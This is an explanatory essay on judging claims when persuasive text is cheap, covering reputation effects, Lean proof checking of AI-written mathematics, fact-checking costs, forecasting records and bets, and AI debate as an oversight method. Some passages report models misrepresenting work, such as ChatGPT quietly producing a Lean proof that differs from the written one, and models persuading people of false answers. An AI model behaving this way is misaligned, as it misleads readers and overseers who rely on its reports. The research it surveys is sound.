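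Reputation can also distort how experts judge the work they do read. In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the colleague's name and 48% of those who saw no name.

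Many journals hide authors' names to prevent this, but reviewers then have only the text to judge, and polished text is less informative than it used to be. Editors can ease this problem by checking who the author is and keeping the name from reviewers. A personhood credential could also show that a human submitted the paper without revealing who. Neither would help an unknown author whose paper an editor rejects before review.

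Trusted people use AI too. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. A reporter's byline still gives readers much of the assurance it used to if she checks every line of a model's draft. But if she only skims the draft, readers who trust her are relying on reasoning she may never have thought through. Schwitzgebel has a similar worry about experts who approve a model's phrasing.

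Interested parties can also buy the use of a trusted name. In 1967 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a review by Harvard scientists that played down the role of sugar in heart disease. A sugar industry foundation had paid them, but the article didn't mention this, and researchers didn't publish evidence of the payment until 2016. Whether or not the money changed the conclusions, readers who trusted Harvard and the journal couldn't take the sponsor's interest into account.

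Others steal a trusted source's name. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes. The account was genuine, so checking where the message came from would have given people more reason to believe it. But reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded, and the market soon recovered.

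## Which claims can be checked without trusting the speaker?

Reporters at the White House could easily check the hacked Associated Press message, but few claims are that easy to check. Even when a claim passes a check, that often proves less than readers assume. The table shows how to check seven kinds of claim without relying on the person making them. Most of the examples could come from an essay on the four-day school week.

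| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it | What a pass settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The sum of two even numbers is even | Run it through a proof-checking program | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement means what the author claims |
| Running code | This program ranks districts by exam results | Run it on data with a known answer | It works on that data | Whether it works on other data |
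| Calculation | 12 of 20 districts is 60% | Redo it | The arithmetic | Whether 12 and 20 are the right numbers |
| Quotation or citation | The state's report found that results rose | Open the report | The report contains that finding | Whether the finding is right |
| Measurement | Results in one district rose by four points | Get the original data, or measure again | The size of the rise, within a margin of error | Why results rose |
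| Causal claim | The short week raised results | Compare similar districts, ideally assigned at random | Whether it probably made a difference there | Whether it would elsewhere |
| Value judgement | Better results are worth an extra day of childcare | Check the facts behind it | Only those facts | How much results and childcare matter |

Checks further down the table generally require trusting more people. Anyone with a calculator can redo a percentage, but an exam result depends on the school having recorded it accurately, and few readers can run a trial. Readers can still check the essay without relying on its writer, by getting the figures from the exam board and seeing whether the study included similar districts that kept five days. Two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the short week is worth it. Predictions can't be checked until the outcome is known.

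Even to check a quotation, a reader has to confirm who wrote the words as well as find them. According to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent*, New York University Press withdrew a history of intelligent design and destroyed its stock because the author had mistaken a passage in a court ruling for a quotation from the scholar Michael Behe.

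### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. To prove in Lean, a widely used one, that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author would go through roughly these steps:

1. She states the claim in Lean's formal language, using a definition of "even" from its library, such as "twice some whole number".
2. She gives the reasoning. If the numbers are 2k and 2m, their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m), so it is also twice a whole number.
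3. Lean expands this into very small steps, each of which cites a definition, an axiom or a theorem that someone has already proved. Rewriting 2k + 2m as 2(k + m), for example, cites the distributive law.
4. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

A proof checker's kernel rejects a proof that has "clearly" in place of a missing step, because no rule allows it. The author can still mark a step as unfinished or add an axiom of her own, so anyone checking the proof has to confirm that she did neither. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim of such checking as removing expertise and persuasion. A valid proof is just as valid after 4,000 failed attempts, whereas a garage's note to a driver is weaker evidence if the garage privately tried out ten and showed only one.

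Formalising proofs used to be slow. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results that came with complete Lean proofs at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading them.

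OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

One of the most striking results, from October, has held up. It shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. The manuscript came with a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues link to a replication of the check. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis puts all the zeros in question at a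 real part of exactly 1/2, so his proof also confirms the October result.

Other results were still in doubt in late November. Nobody had yet verified OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the proof had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anybody understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). A manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, relied on two other manuscripts from the same release. Those two were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

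Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the proofs without Lean versions. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A valid Lean proof would show that a paper's theorem was true even if the paper was so badly written that readers who judge by style would throw it away.

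### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Lean can confirm that a formal statement is true, but somebody still has to check that it is the statement the author claims to have proved. A small slip in writing the formal statement can make it far easier to prove. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

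Experts make these slips too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven more cases the error was in the published paper, which had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

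Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, which nobody could read in a day, but volunteers certified it the day after he released it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that its theorem was the vetted statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

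An accurate formal statement can be weaker than the press release about it. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rigorously exists, and said this was part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence that the official problem description excludes. If so, the announcement could be misleading even if the proof has no errors.

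A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this proof, ChatGPT used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result.

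Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on Lean, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it herself.

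### The cost of checking facts

No proof assistant can check an ordinary conversation, so somebody has to look up its claims. Suppose a conversation contains 13 checkable claims, about as many as the models made when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed them to a debater's pace. If each claim takes five minutes to check, all 13 take 65 minutes. Disputed claims are likely to take longer, since professional fact-checkers can spend a day on one.

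Checking a random sample takes less time than checking all 13 claims. If four of the 13 are false, three picked at random will include at least one false claim 71% of the time. But if only one is false, three random checks will miss it 77% of the time. A reader with fifteen minutes should therefore start with the claims that the conclusion depends on.

AI systems check facts much faster than people, with mixed accuracy. In the 2025 round of AVeriTeC, a research contest in automated fact-checking, the best system gave the right verdict with adequate evidence for 33% of claims. The organisers allowed only freely available models running on a single graphics card, with a minute per claim. A year earlier, when teams could use commercial models and the scoring was different, the best result was 63%. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists assess about 3,000 answers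 that four popular AI assistants gave to news questions, and found major accuracy problems in 20%. The AI fact-checker in the 19-model persuasion study did better, agreeing closely with professionals.

An imperfect checker can still be useful. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 18 false claims and 8 true ones, so nearly a third of its warnings are mistaken. But 97% of the claims it passes are true, compared with 80% before the check.

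The newest models miss errors too, at least in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft that leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked twelve times without finding an error. A specialised tool called OSVerify then found one. The same tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, though their main conclusions survived. These case studies don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms. Still, a reader can check for herself whether a specific error reported by an AI checker is real, whereas if the checker reports none, she has to trust that it didn't miss any.

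### When every claim passes

Checking claims one at a time doesn't catch arguments that mislead with true statements. GPT-4o made such arguments when it promoted conspiracy theories under instructions to be accurate. Similarly, an essay might correctly report that results rose by four points after a district adopted a shorter school week. If results rose by five points in neighbouring districts that kept a five-day week, the four-point rise doesn't support the shorter week, but a fact-checker would still mark the sentence true.

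Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) found in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* that accurate but misleading content can do more damage than outright falsehoods. In early 2021 nearly 55 million people saw a Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. The headline was accurate, but nobody had shown that the vaccine killed him. Allen and colleagues estimate that vaccine-sceptical content not flagged by fact-checkers reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged posts did, mainly because far more people saw it.

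Wording can also mislead. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found papers that already contained the solutions. A fact-check would have caught the false claim that the problems were unsolved. But "found solutions" was literally true, and many readers took it to mean that GPT-5 had worked them out.

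### What a checkable argument should include

A writer can make checking much cheaper. An essay arguing that the short week raises results could include:

- a link to the exact page or table behind each factual claim
- results for every district that has tried the short week, and the rule for choosing the ones it discusses
- its calculations, as a spreadsheet or code that readers can run
- a finding that would show its conclusion to be wrong.

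A reader who had results for every district could see that the writer had picked five good ones out of twenty. An advisory group on mathematics and AI wants similar disclosure from AI companies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The group is asking them to publish Lean proofs and explain how they selected their problems. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A high failure rate would be a reason for more caution about results without a valid Lean proof, but it would make no difference to results that have one.

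A language model can write all these extras as easily as the essay itself, and it can make them up. But anyone who tries to open an invented source will find that it isn't there. Failure conditions need a closer look, because one like "I would change my mind if good evidence appeared" rules nothing out. A better one would be "This essay is wrong if results rise just as fast in similar districts that keep a five-day week", which anyone with the exam data could test.

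Readers who ignored every essay without these extras would save a lot of time, but they would also ignore a teacher who has seen the short week go badly in her own classroom and has no data to link to.

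## Can track records and bets replace persuasive argument?

A teacher with no data can still predict what will happen when the next district adopts a four-day school week, and anyone can check later whether she was right. If she does this often, she builds a track record, a list of past predictions scored against what happened. A language model could help her explain her predictions, but a better explanation wouldn't make them more likely to come true.

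### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score predictions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The forecaster gives each event a probability p. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average of (p − o)² over all her forecasts. A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast whether exam results will rise in each of ten districts, and results rise in eight.

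| Forecast for every district | Penalty when results rise | Penalty when they don't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster sounded more certain than the first and scored worse for it. If an event's true probability is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, so she does best by giving the probability she believes. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, expressions of complete certainty were associated with more agreement.

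The first forecaster could still do better, because she gave every district the same probability. Someone who gave 95% to the eight districts that improved and 5% to the other two would score 0.0025.

Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions. Anyone can score close to zero by predicting near-certain events, such as schools opening on Monday. The scale can also differ. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tested language models on football matches, used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.

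Differences between good forecasters are also small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published scores from ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test. Members of the public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096.

It takes many questions to tell skill from luck. Suppose a columnist gets 14 of 20 yes-or-no predictions right. The likelihood ratio for "she is right 70% of the time" against "she is guessing" is:

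(0.7/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.5)⁶ ≈ 5.2

A reader who thought the two equally likely should now be 84% confident that the columnist has skill. If she thought at first that only one columnist in ten was that good, she should be 37% confident. With 42 right out of 60, the ratio would be about 139, but a columnist who makes five checkable predictions a year would need 12 years to make 60. An AI model can answer 60 questions in an afternoon, but the outcomes may not be known until after its developer has replaced it.

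### Bets and prediction markets

A bet makes false confidence expensive. Suppose the columnist writes that she is 95% sure results will rise in a district, and a reader offers her a bet at those odds. She wins £5 if they rise and pays £95 if they don't. If the real chance is 80%, she loses £15 on average. Having a model write her column would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't reduce her expected loss on the bet.

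Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let many people bet against one another. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens. If the contract costs 70 cents and a trader thinks the event is 85% likely, she expects to make 15 cents on average by buying it, and her purchase pushes the price up. A trader who buys because of a convincing but wrong article tends to lose money to someone who checked the article's claims. A reader can therefore treat the price as a rough probability without judging the arguments behind it.

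Track records and bets work best for questions that will be settled soon. If savings earn 4% a year, a pound in 2040 is worth about 58p today, so even a trader who is 90% sure of an event would pay only 52p for a contract that pays £1 in 2040 if it happens, unless the market pays interest. Forecasting records are also less useful for distant questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 superforecasters and subject experts who forecast threats to humanity in 2022, with rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so their scores so far give a reader little help in deciding which group to believe about the rest of the century, on which they disagreed.

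Bettors also need to agree on what counts as winning. "The short week will help schools" is too vague, and even "average maths results will rise by two points by June 2028" leaves room for a dispute if the state changes the exam. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions and that people game the rules for settling them.

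Refusing to bet doesn't show that somebody is bluffing, because a £95 loss would mean a week's food to some people and nothing to others. People may also refuse because they know their opponent has better tools. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the AI forecasting company Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets, leaving little profit for ordinary traders without expensive tools. Wealthy traders can also move prices. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through Polymarket. He won, but while he was buying, nobody watching the price could tell whether it reflected better information or only his wealth.

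Value judgements, such as whether better results are worth an extra day of childcare, have no outcome to bet on.

Other bets have an outcome that would stop the winner from collecting, such as human extinction. In that case, the pessimist can take the money up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. But this is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone might accept the terms just to borrow money.

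### Do people learn from an adviser's record?

A record helps only if listeners use it. Jones and colleagues tested whether they do in four experiments with two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants first answered 30 questions alone and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often the participant switched to its answer.

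The first three experiments used students and GPT-4.5. The fourth used adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. "Feedback" means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Participant's confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Switched after an always-right adviser | After a half-right adviser | After an always-wrong adviser |
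|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI (123 people) | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI (128 people) | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | High, and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | High, and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | High | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

People who received feedback relied more on an AI that had been right. When people received no feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

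Even feedback didn't protect people well. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. On two-choice questions, someone who believed an adviser was always wrong could pick the other answer.

Some people without feedback did resist false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had heard four false arguments were no warier in the fifth conversation. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study did grow warier of Claude's wrong answers, perhaps because they, unlike these students, earned money for being right.

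People also trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to the adviser's answer if it came from GPT-5 and 50% if it came from a human. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time. A good record clearly helped GPT-5, but not the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often knew too little to explain even a correct answer well, so their explanations undid the benefit of having been right.

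Arguing for the right answer helped the human advisers more than it helped GPT-5. On the fifth question, the humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, a ratio of about 2. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2, and that gap could be due to chance. Humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a wrong answer after giving the right one themselves, which may mean that lying is harder for people than for a model.

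Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI's advantage when arguing for true answers rather than false ones was about one percentage point with listeners who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points with those who were 90% confident. More confident people were harder to persuade when their first answer was right, but confidence made less difference when it was wrong. True answers had no advantage when the AI only stated an answer in one line, so something about the conversation helped people notice false ones.

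GPT-4.5 also had trouble arguing for some false answers. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles daily reaches half its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5.

These were five short conversations in one sitting, and people might learn more over months of use. But they might also get less feedback, since advice about a diet or a career can take years to prove good or bad.

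### How to fake a good record

In the third experiment, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer, in which they had been about 95% confident on average, on a model's advice. That advice, the model's fifth answer, was always wrong, but the model's record until then was perfect, so trusting it looked sensible. An adviser who wants a false answer to be believed can therefore give true ones first.

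Suppose a garage is honest about nine £50 repairs and then sells the driver a £4,000 gearbox she doesn't need. If it claimed to be 95% sure each time, its Brier score is 0.09, slightly better than the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The score counts every claim equally, so the garage can lie about the most expensive one and still score well. The driver should ask how the garage has behaved when thousands of pounds were at stake, and what it would lose if she found out it had lied. A garage in a small town would lose customers, but someone advising her from an anonymous account could open a new one.

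It is even easier to make many predictions and advertise the ones that come true. A tipster can write to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and divides them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row from someone who knows nothing about shares. A language model could give every recipient a different, well-argued explanation each week.

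Chance alone can do the same when many honest people compete. A guesser has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of 20 yes-or-no questions right, so among 100 guessers at least one almost certainly will. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, examined ForecastBench's results on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and 442 of those with enough results did worse than the market price it had given them. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten the market price. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the market, about 26 would still have appeared better by the usual 5% standard.

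The same caution applies to success stories. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake that much. If a million people tried, luck could produce up to 18 such winners, and nobody would write about the rest. Few people gamble that way, and Preseen has also done well in tournaments, so skill probably played a part. But the tournaments are better evidence of skill, because their results include the failures.

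A record is harder to fake if the forecaster publishes every prediction in advance on a site that doesn't allow deletions, and readers compare her with others on the same questions. Readers should also check whether she could have copied her answers, since copying the market price would have beaten most of the forecasters Dominus examined. A good score earned that way is evidence of the market's accuracy, not her skill. The personhood credentials proposed for online comments could also help, by making it harder for one person to open 1,024 accounts and close all but the luckiest.

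### AI forecasters against people

Until recently, good forecasts from people with proven records were expensive. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of a team of superforecasters at thousands of dollars and the wait at several weeks. AI systems that search for information and combine several models' answers now do about as well as superforecasters on many short-term questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of human and AI forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and 274 AI bots answer the same questions. The professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference almost certainly within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all the bots trailed the professionals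 by 12 points, so it matters which AI forecasters people consult.

AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition that ended in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says recent tournament results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. He still thinks AI is now close to human performance, mainly because it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

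The comparison on ForecastBench is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to object, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for late 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-term ones.

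A good score on short-term questions is weaker evidence about long-term forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system's estimate was 7%, with sensible reasons, such as the 200 or more viruses that cause colds. Its answer also included a warning that the country doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds, so nobody may ever be able to score the forecast. A good Brier score would support the system's probabilities on similar questions, but it wouldn't show that the system's reasons are correct.

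Instead of reading two essays, a school board could still learn something useful by asking a forecaster with a good record how likely results are to rise within two years if the district adopts the short week, and if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts thought they were still behind top superforecasters.

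Even accurate answers could mislead the board. Suppose the forecaster gives 40% with the short week and 60% without it, and outcomes elsewhere match those figures. Struggling districts may be more likely to adopt the short week, perhaps to attract teachers. If so, their results might have been just as poor with five days. The board would need to compare similar districts to find out whether the short week itself lowers results, and people would still have to argue about whether the districts were similar enough.

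## Can AI critics and AI debate protect a listener?

A school board that can't tell whether two districts are similar enough to compare could ask an AI critic to help it judge the arguments. An AI critic is a language model that finds flaws in an argument or argues the other side. The table shows three ways to use one on an essay in favour of the short week.

| Aid | What the board receives | What it still has to judge |
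|---|---|---|
| A critic that lists flaws | Objections to the essay, such as "families in the two districts have very different incomes" | Whether each objection is true, and whether the conclusion survives it |
| An opponent that argues the other side | A separate case against the short week | Which case is stronger, and what both leave out |
| A debate between two models | Both cases, and each model's replies to the other | Which model failed to answer a point that matters |

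The board can't determine from a list of flaws whether the short week works, and reading an opponent's case may just leave it with two convincing essays. In a debate, each model also attacks what looks like the weakest part of the other's case, and some researchers hope this makes the false side easier to recognise.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models each give an answer, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

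In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. She sees only this one exchange, not every argument about both places. But if each model always makes its best reply, the exchange is evidence of how other exchanges would have gone, much as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence of who plays better.

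Debate could also settle questions that are too big for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that would also work for school districts. Suppose a model claims that results rose in 612 of 1,000 districts, and its opponent says this is false. The first model must say how many of the 612 are in the first 500 districts and how many are in the rest. The two figures must add up to 612, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first model then splits that group in half in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single district, and the judge looks up its results. A model whose total was right can give true figures at every step and win.

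This method works because the dispute ends in a fact the judge can check. Irving and colleagues ran a small test of the same idea, in which a program had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it was right 59% of the time. When two other programs took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the right digit and one to support a wrong digit, the first program was right 89% of the time.

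However, the right digit won only 74% of the time when the lying program didn't have to name a wrong digit in advance and could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit. In public arguments, too, the misleading side often doesn't have to defend a specific alternative. The tobacco companies, for example, never had to commit to another cause of lung cancer, because they gained whenever smokers stayed unsure.

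### When the honest side loses

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple mathematical model to show that debate can fail even if nobody lies. The model treats the world as a long list of facts. Each debater truthfully reveals a fixed number of them, N. The judge draws the right conclusions from the facts she sees, except that she ignores how the debaters selected them. Each debater wants her final belief to be closer to his answer than to his opponent's.

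If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all himself, and the judge will get it right. If it depends on even one more, her final belief can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a plan works only if 12 separate things are true, and the judge gives each a 50% chance until she sees the evidence. All 12 are true, but the honest debater has time to show her only ten. She should then give the plan a 25% chance of working, and his opponent can keep her at 25% just by talking about something else.

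An opponent can also use up the honest debater's time. He might point out that one district changed its exam the year it adopted the short week, which sounds damning until someone explains that every district in the state changed its exam that year. If each such point takes one turn to make and three to answer, the judge may lose patience before she hears all the answers.

A short debate can mislead a judge when the evidence consists of many independent facts, because the likelihood ratios of such facts multiply and many weak facts can outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side has two facts with a likelihood ratio of 8 each in its favour, and the other has twenty with a ratio of 1.5 each. If each side can present only two facts, the odds are (8 × 8) / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 28 to 1 in favour of the first side. If the judge could hear all 22, the odds would be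 about 52 to 1 in favour of the second. A judge who started at even odds would therefore be 97% confident in the first side's claim after the short debate, but only 2% confident after hearing all the facts.

Kovařík and Carey suggest repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed, a test that anyone could run with a language model. If the order greatly changes the outcome, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

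### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments used either people or models much weaker than today's. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested debates between people, lasting one or two turns, on reading-comprehension questions. The debates didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with models such as GPT-4-Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the models, but not the judges, could read. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The researchers compared debate to consulting a single adviser, a model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

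Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having each write up to 16 drafts and use the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges less accurate when a lone adviser did it, but more accurate when both debaters did, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. Jones and colleagues suspect that the advantage of arguing for the truth will shrink as models become more persuasive, but each model in their experiments argued without an opponent or a quote checker.

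Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on it and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims such as "cloth masks block less than surgical ones" were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. There were 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The models had reference sources to cite, and participants could ask them questions.

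*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides. The questions were about technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject.

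| Questions about | Correct without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 (2025) | 61% before an adviser, 63% before a debate | 60% | 70% |
| Technical subjects (2026) | 51% before an adviser, 41% before a debate | 49% | 58% |

Debate helped most when the models could show the judge genuine quotes from a text she couldn't see. Carro and colleagues cite later work in which the models had no such advantage over the judge, and debate didn't consistently do better than letting her answer directly.

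About half of the 2026 gain from 41% to 58% could have come from debate making people doubt false beliefs without convincing them of true ones, because people who were confused enough to guess would have scored 50%. In the COVID-19 study, debate clearly beat a single adviser for people with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

Groups did somewhat better than individuals in the 2026 experiments. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debates to 63% afterwards. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy. A school board could therefore have its members read a debate and vote separately before they talk about it.

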